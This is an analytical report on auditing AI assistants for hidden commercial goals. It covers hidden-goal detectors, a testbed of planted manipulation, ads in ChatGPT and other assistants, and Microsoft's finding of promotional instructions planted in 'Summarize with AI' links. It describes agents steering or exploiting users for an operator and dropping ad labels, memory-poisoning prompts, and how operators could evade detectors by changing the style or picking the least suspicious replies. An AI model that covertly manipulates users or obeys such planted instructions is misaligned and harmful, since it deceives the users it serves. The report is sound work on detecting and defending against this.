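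A wrong attribution could lead a regulator to accuse an innocent company. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave AI agents access to personal information such as a user's emails, then had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. When users made identical requests, eight of the 13 agents systematically chose more expensive options for the wealthier ones, though nobody had told them to. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. An auditor who found this pattern in a travel company's assistant might reasonably but wrongly suspect a sales instruction.

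Knowing the model's usual advice would help an auditor detect a hidden goal. In the open-source models, an assistant with a hidden goal was about 1.9 times as likely to push the operator's option as one without a goal (26.2% against 13.9%). A single push nearly doubles the odds of a hidden goal, but if such goals are rare, the odds remain low. An auditor who could question both versions would need about 160 independent replies from each to detect a difference of this size reliably, by the standards of the earlier hotel example. An auditor with only one transcript and no neutral version can't make this comparison or learn the model's usual advice.

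### Training on several ways of hiding a goal

The original detectors had been trained only on assistants that made little effort to hide their goals. When Jiang and colleagues trained a new detector on replies from hidden-goal assistants posing as neutral advisers, the AUROC for attribution rose to about 95% on further replies of that kind. This suggests that the replies contained useful clues, but the original detectors had learned to rely on different ones.

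An auditor doesn't know in advance how an operator will hide its goal, so the researchers also trained detectors on a mixture of the direct, policy, points and neutral-adviser instructions. On closed models posing as neutral advisers, AUROC rose from 53.3% to 84.3%. On the other three instructions, it fell by less than 2 points. The mixture contained no more replies than the original training set, so the improvement came from the variety of instructions.

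The variety in the training data has to include hidden goals. Detectors trained on a mixture of the direct, policy and points instructions, none of which hid the goal, reached only 59.5% on the open-source neutral advisers. Detectors trained on the direct instruction, the caring friend and plain facts reached 81.7% without any neutral advisers in their training data, still 13.6 points below a detector trained on neutral advisers. For plain facts, leaving the style out of training lowered the score by 19.8 points. As with new styles of inserted advertising, an operator can lower a detector's score by changing a sentence in the prompt.

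The detectors may also have learned to recognise the writing style rather than the goal. All the innocent pushes in these tests came from assistants with no goal and no special instructions about style, so a detector could do well on the plain-facts test by recognising a calm, factual tone. A detector trained only on plain facts reached 99.6% on that style but 45.9% on the direct instruction, where the goal was far less disguised. The detector trained on neutral advisers also did poorly on the direct instruction, at 57.9%.

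Many honest companies presumably want their assistants to sound neutral and factual, but Jiang and colleagues did not include a control in which the assistant had to write in each style without having a goal. If a detector also flagged those replies, its high scores would be weak evidence that it could attribute a push to an operator. The control would be cheap to run with the same open-source models, and an auditor should run it before using such a detector to accuse anyone.

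An operator could go further than choosing a new style and keep only the version of each reply that a detector rates least suspicious, as the Carnegie Mellon team did. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, but nothing in their method would prevent it.

### A register of commercial goals

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. If the airline had registered the promotion of vouchers, an auditor with the customer's complaint could attribute the response to that goal by checking the register instead of inferring it from the wording. They make the suggestion in one sentence and don't say who would keep the register, who could read it or what would happen to operators who left something out.

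Platforms that host assistants for many companies seem the natural place to start. Research that Jiang and colleagues cite found third-party chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites. A company that supplies such a plugin could ask each customer to state the assistant's goal during setup. If it also stores the system prompt, it could automatically compare the prompt with the stated goal. An airline that builds its own assistant would have no such supplier, so a regulator would have to impose the requirement on the airline directly.

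A register would also reduce the number of answers an auditor needs for a statistical test. If an entry lists vouchers, the auditor can test vouchers alone instead of many products. The entry wouldn't prove that the sales goal caused any particular reply, since the assistant might have recommended the voucher anyway, but it would give the auditor reason to think this more likely, even before reading any replies.

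An operator with a secret sales goal could leave it out of the register, or register something vague such as "helping customers find suitable products". The auditor would then have to detect the goal from the outside, at least until a leaked prompt or an inspection exposed it. The register would make a leak more useful, because the regulator could compare the leaked prompt with the register and penalise the omission without having to prove that the assistant had misled a particular customer. A register could also miss aims that come from training rather than from the operator's instructions, because the operator may not know about them.

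Publishing the entries would probably help auditors more than customers. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some participants were warned that the assistant would promote certain books, and each of those books was labeled "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a promoted book, which was not significantly lower than the 61.2% among those who got no warning. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and it was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. A database entry is unlikely to protect customers who wouldn't change their minds after a warning on the screen.

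### From test scenarios to real customer chats

All the scenarios in the study were invented, in English, and limited to one message and one reply. The customer named both options, so the assistant couldn't pursue its sales goal by leaving one out. In a real chat, the airline's customer might ask only what happens after a cancellation, and the assistant could describe the voucher without saying that refunds exist. Neither the exploitation detector nor the attribution detector has been tested on such omissions.

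Real conversations can also run for many messages. An assistant might ask about the customer's budget in its second reply and use the answer in its sixth, with each reply looking harmless by itself. The fine-tuned detectors read at most 512 tokens, so an auditor would have to split a long chat into parts or use a different model. But a longer chat also gives the auditor more text to judge and the customer more chances to test the advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four requests that users could add when an operator had told the assistant to favour sponsored products. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models. If an assistant drops its recommendation after such a request, the change is suspicious but doesn't prove that the assistant has a sales goal.

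Customers also describe their troubles in their own words. Jiang and colleagues used one fixed sentence for each situation in most of their tests. When they replaced it with wordings the detector had not seen, such as one about living from one pay cheque to the next, AUROC for recognising exploitation fell by 6.2 points. Someone who mentions a sick child or a lost job may reveal that they are short of money without mentioning money.

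Finally, every goal in the study opposed the model's own recommendation. Many real goals will agree with it, as when a hotel chain's assistant is told to recommend a room it would have recommended anyway. The replies with and without the goal may then be nearly identical, and no detector could tell which came from the assistant with the goal. Customers lose little until the room stops being the best choice and the assistant keeps recommending it.

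## Ten kinds of hidden intention, and the problem of rare cases

Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors to recognise sales goals. An auditor examining an unfamiliar assistant may not know what kind of influence to look for, because the assistant could also frighten its users, flatter them or invent experts. Srivastav and colleagues tested detectors on ten kinds of covert influence, which they call hidden intentions: vagueness, false authority, needless refusals, invented consensus, unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, flattery of the user's beliefs, emotional manipulation and disinformation. They conclude that detection is fundamentally difficult, partly because auditors can't list every kind in advance and steered answers are probably rare.

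### A testbed with planted behaviour

The researchers had ChatGPT write 4,000 prompts, 400 for each kind of hidden intention. Each kind had two settings, with 200 prompts per setting. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, wrote the answers. For commercial manipulation, the assistant promoted Mercedes in one setting when users asked about cars, and Lenovo in the other when they asked about laptops. Half of the answers in each setting contained the planted behaviour, and the researchers knew which half because their own software had triggered it.

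One user asked which car to buy for high-mileage driving. The assistant praised the Mercedes E-Class for its comfort, engine and safety, listed a Honda, a Toyota, an Audi and a BMW as alternatives, and then returned to the Mercedes, calling it hard to beat.

Three annotators read 40 answers of each kind without seeing the labels. For commercial manipulation, their majority verdict matched the label on 38 of the 40. But two of the three co-wrote the paper and probably knew which brands to watch for.

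Srivastav and colleagues call this a best case for the detector. The steering is overt, each answer is meant to contain at most one kind, and each conversation ends after one reply. A detector that fails here should do worse on subtle steering spread over a long chat. That reasoning is sound for an auditor who has only one answer to read, but many auditors have more information. They may know which company runs the assistant, and they can often ask it similar questions.

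### Classifiers that recognised the topic

The researchers first tried simple classifiers. They converted each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and trained a separate classifier for each kind of hidden intention.

After training on one setting, such as Mercedes, the classifiers did very well on new answers from that setting but flagged many honest answers about the same topic. Judging by the published examples, this may be because the innocent answers in the Mercedes setting were about other subjects, such as photo-organising software, so a classifier could succeed just by recognising questions about cars.

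Adding honest answers about cars to the training data removed that shortcut, but the classifiers still failed on steering in a new context, such as promoting Lenovo laptops. F1 fell below 0.15 for several kinds of hidden intention. This test contained only steered answers, so an F1 of 0.15 would mean a recall of about 8%. The classifiers did moderately well on a few kinds, but only because the answers shared stock phrases.

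*The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar failure in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 100% to below 10% when the researchers removed the most predictive words. By contrast, rewording telltale phrases barely affected Jiang and colleagues' exploitation detector, which was trained on hundreds of scenarios, whereas each of these classifiers was trained on one setting. The result is a good reason not to train a detector on a single brand, but it doesn't show that trained classifiers in general can't recognise steering.

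### Telling a judge what to look for

Zero-shot judges need no training examples, so they can't mistake cars for manipulation in the same way. Srivastav and colleagues gave each judge a question and its answer, with one of three prompts. The first described the kind of hidden intention to look for, the second defined all ten kinds, and the third asked only for signs of hidden influence. The table shows the results for the three models they tested with every prompt. FPR stands for false positive rate.

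| Model | What the prompt defined | Recall, all kinds | FPR, all kinds | F1, all kinds | Recall, commercial | FPR, commercial | F1, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right kind | 88% | 10% | 0.89 | 68% | 13% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten kinds | 91% | 29% | 0.83 | 93% | 31% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 80% | 19% | 0.77 | 97% | 32% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | The right kind | 82% | 11% | 0.84 | 49% | 18% | 0.59 |
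| GPT-5.4 | All ten kinds | 82% | 21% | 0.78 | over 99% | 53% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 73% | 10% | 0.75 | 87% | 27% | 0.81 |
| o3 | The right kind | 78% | 10% | 0.81 | 36% | 9% | 0.50 |
| o3 | All ten kinds | 67% | 13% | 0.71 | 38% | 12% | 0.50 |
| o3 | None | 48% | 3% | 0.57 | 56% | 11% | 0.67 |

On average across the ten kinds of hidden intention, every model did best when the prompt named the right kind. An auditor who suspects a specific kind should therefore name it in the prompt. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions nearly tripled its false positive rate, perhaps because each definition is another possible reason to flag an innocent answer.

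Without definitions, some models became too lenient and others too strict. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the steered answers. Claude Opus 4, which the researchers tested with two of the prompts, missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the innocent answers.

Vagueness was the hardest kind to find without a definition. GPT-4.1 missed 23% of vague answers when the prompt described vagueness and 96% when it didn't. Phrases like "many factors could be involved" presumably pass for ordinary caution unless the auditor has decided to count them as vague.

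### Why commercial manipulation was different

For commercial manipulation, the order reversed. All three models in the table, and four of the eight others that Srivastav and colleagues tested, had their highest F1 when the prompt didn't mention it. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of the promotional answers when asked to look for commercial manipulation, but only 13.5% when asked to look for hidden influence in general.

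The wording of the prompt may explain this result. Its five examples of commercial manipulation included promoting products affiliated with the AI's developer and recommending a single product instead of balanced options. The Mercedes answer named four rival cars, and nothing in it connected Mercedes to a developer. A judge that applied these examples literally could easily find no manipulation in the answer. The general prompt covered framing and persuasion, which fit the answer better.

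The scoring also favoured the general prompt. A judge that flagged the Mercedes answer for its confident tone got full credit, even if it hadn't detected the promotion. Every judge was prompted for a written justification, so the researchers could check how often this happened, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) gives further evidence that the wording of a judge's prompt matters. It describes a judge that scores how manipulative product texts are, to catch sellers who rewrite their pages to rank higher in AI search. Rewording the prompt barely affected the judge's overall ranking of texts, with AUROC between 94.6% and 99.4%. But across five scorings, only 71.7% of 180 texts about cars got the same verdict each time. An auditor should therefore test several wordings before relying on a verdict about one answer.

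### From recall to precision

Half of the answers in the testbed were steered. To find out how a detector would perform when steering is rarer, let π be the prevalence. Out of all answers, the detector correctly flags a share equal to recall × π and wrongly flags a share equal to the false positive rate × (1 − π). Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged answer really is steered:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

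With the right kind named in the prompt, GPT-4.1's average error rates give the 32% precision calculated earlier for a prevalence of 5%. If only 1% of answers are steered, its precision is

0.88 × 0.01 / (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.08

An auditor who checked 10,000 answers would then have 88 correct flags, 990 false alarms and 12 missed cases.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. It states the formula's main assumption, which is that the spread of scores within each group of answers, steered and innocent, stays the same however rare steering is. The formula therefore can't correct for real-world innocent answers that look different from those in the test.

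The next table applies the formula to four detectors. Two are GPT-4.1 with the right kind of hidden intention named in the prompt. The first uses its average error rates, and the second uses its error rates for commercial manipulation. The other two detectors look for inserted ads.

| Prevalence | GPT-4.1, average of ten kinds | GPT-4.1, commercial manipulation | Best 2025 competition detector, unfamiliar ads | ModernBERT token classifier, familiar ads |
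|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 49% | 37% | 49% | 98% |
| 5% | 32% | 22% | 31% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 30% |

F1 on a balanced test can be a poor guide to performance on rare cases. Given no definitions, o3 had the lowest average F1 in the earlier table, 0.57. But it flagged only about 3% of answers without a hidden intention, so at 1% prevalence its precision would be about 14%, higher than GPT-4.1's 8% with the right definition. An auditor with little time to read flagged answers might prefer o3 if they could accept missing half of the true cases.

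### How low the false positive rate has to be

At 1% prevalence, a detector with 88% recall needs a false positive rate below 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. It needs a rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

Srivastav and colleagues' testbed has only about 200 innocent answers for each kind, too few to confirm rates this low. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on invented consensus when the prompt described it, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of innocent answers would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 200 of them. At 1% prevalence, that detector's precision would be only 40%.

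The token version of ModernBERT, which marks the words that belong to an inserted ad, comes closer to the required standard. The scores in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* imply about ten false alarms among 4,316 ad-free answers, a rate of 0.23%. At 1% prevalence, precision would then be about 81%, although with so few false alarms the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

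This figure applies only to answers like those in the test. In the 2025 competition whose results Heineking and colleagues presented, the best detector had to find ads in a collection it had not trained on. Its scores imply a false positive rate of about 9%. At 1% prevalence, it would be no more precise than GPT-4.1 was at detecting hidden intentions.

### Is the difficulty fundamental?

Srivastav and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act, which bans certain manipulative AI systems, assumes a detection ability that auditors don't yet have. Their results support this claim for a regulator that uses one general prompt to screen single answers from every chatbot, but are weaker evidence that detection will stay this difficult.

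When hidden intentions are rare, any detector's flags are less reliable, but rarity doesn't limit how low the false positive rate can go. Prevalence also depends on where an auditor looks. Steered answers may be rare among all chatbot answers but make up about half of those from one airline's assistant. Pushes were about that common in Jiang and colleagues' tests of open-source models given a direct sales instruction. An auditor who starts from complaints, or from a company with a reason to steer, should get more reliable flags from the same detector.

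Combining several answers from each assistant also helps. Suppose an auditor asks each of 1,000 assistants 20 different questions about cars, and ten of the assistants always promote one make. At its error rates for commercial manipulation, GPT-4.1 would flag about 14 of the 20 answers from a steered assistant and two or three from an honest one. If the auditor investigated every assistant with at least nine flags, they would almost certainly catch at least nine of the ten steered assistants and, on average, suspect fewer than one honest assistant.

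This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A model whose outputs happen to favor Audis would probably trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. The judge would then have found a real bias, and the auditor's only mistake would be attributing it to a hidden goal.

#### A second review

Auditors can also check flagged answers a second time before acting on them. In the example with 10,000 answers, GPT-4.1 flags 1,078. If a second judge had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, 77 true cases and 99 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 8% to 44%, but the number of missed cases would rise from 12 to 23.

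In practice, two judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, the detectors MiniLM and MPNet both missed, on average, 45% of the ads that at least one of them missed. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be no more than about 25%, even on the ads they found hardest. A person who can check prices and alternatives makes a better second reviewer, because they have evidence that the judge lacked.

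#### Narrower questions and newer judges

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports better results from a judge that looked for eight specific signs of manipulation. Professors who study persuasion and deception labelled clear examples with and without each sign. On these examples, the judge had 94.8% accuracy, 92.8% precision and 93.8% recall.

On another set of human labels, the judge's accuracy was 57.3%. The researchers trusted the judge more than the lay annotators because it agreed more often with experts. But Krippendorff's alpha between the experts and the judge was 0.15, not far above chance. Narrow questions seem to work well on clear cases, but the other cases may have no agreed answer.

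Srivastav and colleagues also claim that more capable models don't close the gap. They compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, and with no definitions GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower average F1 (0.75 against 0.77). But it also had a lower false positive rate (10% against 19%). At 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 7%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 was therefore the better judge for rare cases, although neither was good enough. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, but it appears that no one has published results for them on this testbed or a reply to the paper.

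Better reasoning may not be enough either. The researchers read the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, another of their judges, and found that it often led the model to classify a manipulative answer as harmless. The model had no prices, contracts or earlier answers to check its reasoning against.

A judge that gives a score instead of a yes or no would at least let auditors choose how many false alarms to accept, but they would have to set the threshold carefully. The *SCI-Defense* judge ranked texts with added source citations well (AUROC 95.2%) but flagged only 12.7% of them at the threshold in use.

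### What would a neutral answer look like?

In the testbed, an innocent answer is whatever the model writes when the software doesn't trigger the planted behaviour. Outsiders can't turn off the trigger in a real assistant, so they need another way to define an innocent answer. Srivastav and colleagues call this an open research question, because the line between helpful persuasion and manipulation depends on the user, the subject and the earlier conversation.

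Their work uses two conflicting standards. In addition to building the testbed, they ran a case study in which they gave three ordinary models five prompts for each kind of hidden intention, and every model produced at least one example. A small DeepSeek model, asked whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng to friends who wanted a cheap and sturdy car, wrote about "Cheapskate Chevrolet" and favoured Dongfeng. The researchers count this as commercial manipulation, but by the testbed's standard it would not count as manipulation, because nobody had triggered it. The model may have garbled the user's request for something cheap.

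Requiring a balanced list of products doesn't reliably separate promotional answers from innocent ones. One of the testbed's innocent answers called the Audi A6 a "standout" for adaptive cruise control, then listed a Mercedes, a Honda and a Subaru. The promotional answer about high-mileage driving listed even more makes. And if one car is the best choice for a particular driver, an honest adviser should recommend it.

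Another approach is to give the detector neutral reference texts for comparison, as Samuel Stalder did at Touché (2026). For product advice, someone would first have to write the reference text, which means deciding, for example, which cars a neutral adviser would name.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by choosing questions with checkable answers. They could specify a budget, an annual mileage and a minimum safety rating, and list the cars that qualify before they question the assistant. If the assistant then recommended a car that wasn't on the list, they could show that the advice was poor without defining neutrality. But an operator could still pass this test by promoting its chosen make only when one of that make's cars qualified.

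## Assistants in public use: labelled ads, planted instructions and outside checks

Researchers could test detectors on chatbot answers because they had planted most of the steering themselves. Users of ChatGPT or Copilot have to rely on what the company tells them about its advertising. Companies that sell ads around their assistants generally put the ads in labelled boxes, and OpenAI also promises that ads don't affect the answers. Software can easily find a labelled box, but testing OpenAI's promise takes a carefully designed comparison.

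### Which assistants carry ads

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would carry ads and began testing them in the US on 9 February. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue from the ads at an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

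Google extended the ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. It has also tested ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, but not in its Gemini app. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Google said in January 2026 it had no current plans for ads in the app. Those plans seem to have changed by 7 December, when *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) described an opening at Google DeepMind for an engineering director to develop ads for the app. The ads would be based on what several messages in a chat suggest the user might buy. Google later made the job title less explicit but left the advertising work in the description.

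*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) gives the best overview of most other assistants, compiling what companies had officially documented by May 2026. The table combines its findings with the later news about ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Assistant | Paid ads | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Labelled ads appear below the answer and do not influence it |
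| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Ads appear below the answer, with an "ad voice" explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Ads appear above, below or, in some countries, within the overview |
| Google Gemini app | Not yet | Google is hiring to develop them |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in chats | Conversations may influence the ads people see elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
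| Perplexity | None in product listings | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Grok (xAI) | No official ad product found | – |
| Claude | No | Advertisers do not influence answers, and there are no unsolicited product placements |

Perplexity launched ads in November 2024 and dropped them in February 2026, according to Deep Marketing, a marketing blog.

Qiu and Mei found no company that openly auctions places inside the text of an answer, as economists have proposed.

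### What OpenAI's promise covers

OpenAI makes a more detailed promise than the other companies that sell ads. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the model's responses. ChatGPT cannot see the ad below its answer unless the user shares it to discuss it.

The advertising system reads the conversation. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, it uses its own language model to interpret what the user wants over several messages and to run the auction. So OpenAI is promising that information flows from the conversation to the advertising system but not back. An outsider can see the answer and the ad, but not the connection between the assistant and the advertising system.

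A company can also earn money from a recommendation without selling an ad. DesignRush quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would never take money to change placement. But he liked the idea of a fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Such a fee would give OpenAI a reason to recommend buying something, even if it didn't care which shop made the sale.

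In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people chat with a business's own agent after clicking its ad. A user who clicks a hotel chain's ad knows that the agent works for the chain, but not what the chain has told it to do. The agent could exploit a customer's shortage of money, as the airline's assistant did. Because the sponsor is known, an auditor could attribute the exploitation more easily than in the airline case, but would find it no easier to recognise.

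### Finding and removing a labelled ad

Ordinary ad blockers block requests to advertising servers and can also hide ads on the page. To hide an ad, a blocker needs something that distinguishes it from the rest of the page, such as the word "Sponsored" or a code that the website uses for its ad boxes.

ChatGPT's ads have a label and a regular position, so a blocker should be able to hide them. It may not be able to stop them from loading if they come from the same server as the answer, because blocking that server would also block ChatGPT. Copilot's ads come with an introduction that links them to the conversation, which the blocker would also have to remove. If OpenAI or Microsoft redesigns its pages, someone has to update the blocking rules.

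Network requests are more useful for showing where a user's information goes than for showing whether an advertiser influenced an answer. *Tracking Conversations* (Wang, 2026) measured web tracking on 20 popular chatbots, whose pages can contain prompts, answers and details of the user's identity. A request to an advertising company might reveal that the company received some of this information. But if a chatbot's operator let an advertiser influence an answer, this could happen entirely on the operator's servers, without any extra request from the browser.

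Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated ChatGPT users with different incomes and racial or ethnic backgrounds. They collected 3,602 labelled ads from more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. All the ads were clearly separate from the answers.

Accounts that represented people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, so they were about a third lower for a household with $20,000 more. The researchers could not tell whether this came from advertisers' choices, the simulated conversations or something else. Whatever the cause, an auditor who uses a single account may get an unrepresentative sample of the advertising.

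*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes a larger collection by SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking brands in search engines and AI answers. The company sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in the US on 23 July 2026. An ad appeared with 12,974 of them (26%), always below the answer. About one in seven ads were no more related to the prompt than an ad chosen at random. For example, a question about a newspaper subscription came with an ad for an electricity company.

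Outsiders can use such collections to check promises about where ads appear. OpenAI says that ads are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics, including personal health and politics. SE Ranking found ads with 28.7% of its healthcare prompts and 28.8% of those on news and politics. These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because many of the news prompts concerned newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, and a question about a healthcare product need not reveal anything about the user's health. Outsiders can see all the evidence, but someone would still have to read the prompts and decide which ones OpenAI's rule should have excluded.

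These methods can't find unlabelled ads written into the answer. Blocking those would require a detector like the ones from the Webis experiments, and no working chatbot ad blocker with one appears to be available yet.

### Testing whether the answers are independent

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities, for the same user in the same situation:

influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

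To test OpenAI's promise, an auditor needs to know how often ChatGPT recommends a brand when the brand is advertising and how often it would recommend it otherwise. No controlled outside test of this kind appears to have been published by December 2026.

SE Ranking also checked whether each advertiser appeared in the answer above its ad. ChatGPT named the brand in 4.4% of these answers (about 576) and cited its website in 3.6% (about 471). Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser's website in 11.5% of cases. Search Engine Land's *Study* infers from the ChatGPT figures that paying for an ad does little to get a brand into the answer.

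The numbers can't support that conclusion because they cover only answers with ads. Suppose ChatGPT would have named these brands in 2% of the same answers if they had not advertised. Advertising would then have more than doubled their mentions, to 4.4%, and the overlap would still look small. If ChatGPT would have named them in 4.4% anyway, advertising had no effect. The comparison with AI Mode doesn't settle the question, since Google may have different advertisers and cite more websites.

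#### Comparisons that mislead

An auditor who compares advertisers with brands that don't advertise, without accounting for popularity, could easily mistake its effect for that of advertising, because companies that can afford a large campaign are often well known already. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in generative search, compares brands' popularity with how often answers mention them.

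Comparing answers that came with a Booking.com ad to answers that didn't could also mislead, because a recommendation of Booking.com might cause the ad to appear, rather than the ad causing the recommendation. OpenAI's system chooses ads partly from the conversation, which can include ChatGPT's own responses.

Before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable, since models change for many reasons. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that the visibility of its clients' brands in ChatGPT started changing on 1 December 2025 and calls this a "smoking gun", but a change that came before the ads is hardly evidence that advertisers bought it. Meikai, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, warns advertisers in its guide *ChatGPT ads in 2026* against measuring a campaign's effect this way. It concluded from its own tracking between March and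 July 2026 that such comparisons mislead.

#### A test that could work

An advertiser could let an auditor switch its campaign on and off at random, for example by country and week. The auditor would ask ChatGPT the same questions throughout and compare how often it named the brand when the campaign was on and when it was off. Because the switching would be random, neither the brand's popularity nor a model update could systematically bias the comparison.

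The test would be affordable for a company like SE Ranking. If advertising raised a brand's rate from 3.4% to 4.4%, the auditor would need about 5,900 answers from each group, by the same calculation as for the hotel brands. SE Ranking ran 48 ChatGPT ads of its own in four countries over roughly two weeks. It published results on impressions, clicks and sign-ups, but not on whether ChatGPT recommended it more often while the ads ran.

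Auditors could run another test without an advertiser's help. People on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages and no access to some tools. An auditor could create similar accounts, turn off ads on a random half of them and ask all the accounts the same questions. The questions should not need the missing tools, or the auditor might mistake the effect of losing them for an effect of ads. This test would be less likely to detect the effect of one brand's campaign, because an account may never get that brand's ads.

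Neither test would detect a bias that affects everyone. If OpenAI trained its model to favour regular advertisers and gave all users the same model, the answers would be equally biased with ads on or off. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot audit such subtle favouritism without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. That seems right for a bias built into the model, but outsiders could use the answers alone to measure influence that starts and stops with an advertising campaign.

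### Instructions planted in links

Outside companies can try to influence an assistant without paying its operator. Some use "Summarize with AI" links containing a prompt that tries to plant a promotion in the assistant's memory, which Microsoft calls *AI recommendation poisoning*. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over a 60-day period and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

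The introduction to Microsoft's report gives slightly different figures for prompts ("over 50") and industries (exactly 14), but the number of companies is 31 throughout. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, wrongly reports over 50 companies.

All 31 companies were real businesses rather than scammers, and one sold security products. Every prompt contained an instruction to remember the company or treat it as a trusted source in later conversations. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory. Free tools let website owners create these buttons without much technical skill, which probably explains why companies in unrelated industries used similar wording.

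#### Evidence in the link

Microsoft's researchers found the planted instructions by examining links rather than the assistants' answers. Each link contains the full prompt, so software can extract it and search for words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A security team that finds a match can read exactly what the company wanted the assistant to do, without knowing how the assistant would normally answer or inferring a hidden goal from its recommendations.

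A simple word search might still flag a harmless request to remember the reader's preferred language, and it would miss an instruction that used other words. Microsoft's count also leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in the emails it reviewed. The report doesn't give the total number of links, so readers can't tell from it how common the practice is.

It is much less clear what happened after people clicked, because Microsoft counted prompts and companies in its report, but not clicks, stored instructions or changed recommendations. The report's story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted instruction is hypothetical. Microsoft did show how a made-up website could be listed as a trusted source in an assistant's memory, but it also said that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers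 could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Copilot.

An outsider could measure the effect fairly easily by opening the links on a random half of their test accounts, waiting a few weeks, and then asking every account for recommendations in the relevant industry. They would need no help from the company that planted the instruction or from the assistant's operator. They could also record whether each assistant had saved the instruction, which would show whether a failed attempt failed at the memory stage or later.

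Users can look for planted instructions themselves, because most assistants let them view and delete stored memories. An instruction found there is better evidence than anything a detector could find in a single recommendation. People who donate conversations to auditors should therefore include their assistant's memory, if they are comfortable sharing it. Otherwise, an auditor might blame the operator for a bias that came from an instruction planted by a button on somebody else's website.

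Promotions can also reach an AI agent through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that supply ads to agents this way. Even if the server labels an ad, the agent may leave the label out of its answer to the user. An auditor who had the server's response could compare it with the answer to check whether the label was missing.

### How suspected cases have come to light

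People discovered the best-documented cases by noticing a strange message or finding an instruction. None of those in the table was first discovered by a detector that judged the assistant's answers.

| Case | How outsiders noticed it | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Planted memory instructions, 2026 | Software searched links in emails | The company's instruction was in the link |
| ChatGPT suggesting the Peloton app, 2025 | Users shared screenshots | OpenAI denied that the suggestion had a financial component |
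| WhatsApp's notes about regulators, 2026 | A data-deletion company inspected web page code | The notes contained the instruction, but nobody had the chatbot's replies |

This is a small and biased sample. Users will take a screenshot when an assistant brings up a fitness app in an unrelated conversation, but they have no reason to take one of a sensible hotel recommendation. The lack of known cases of subtle promotion is therefore only weak evidence that operators don't use it.

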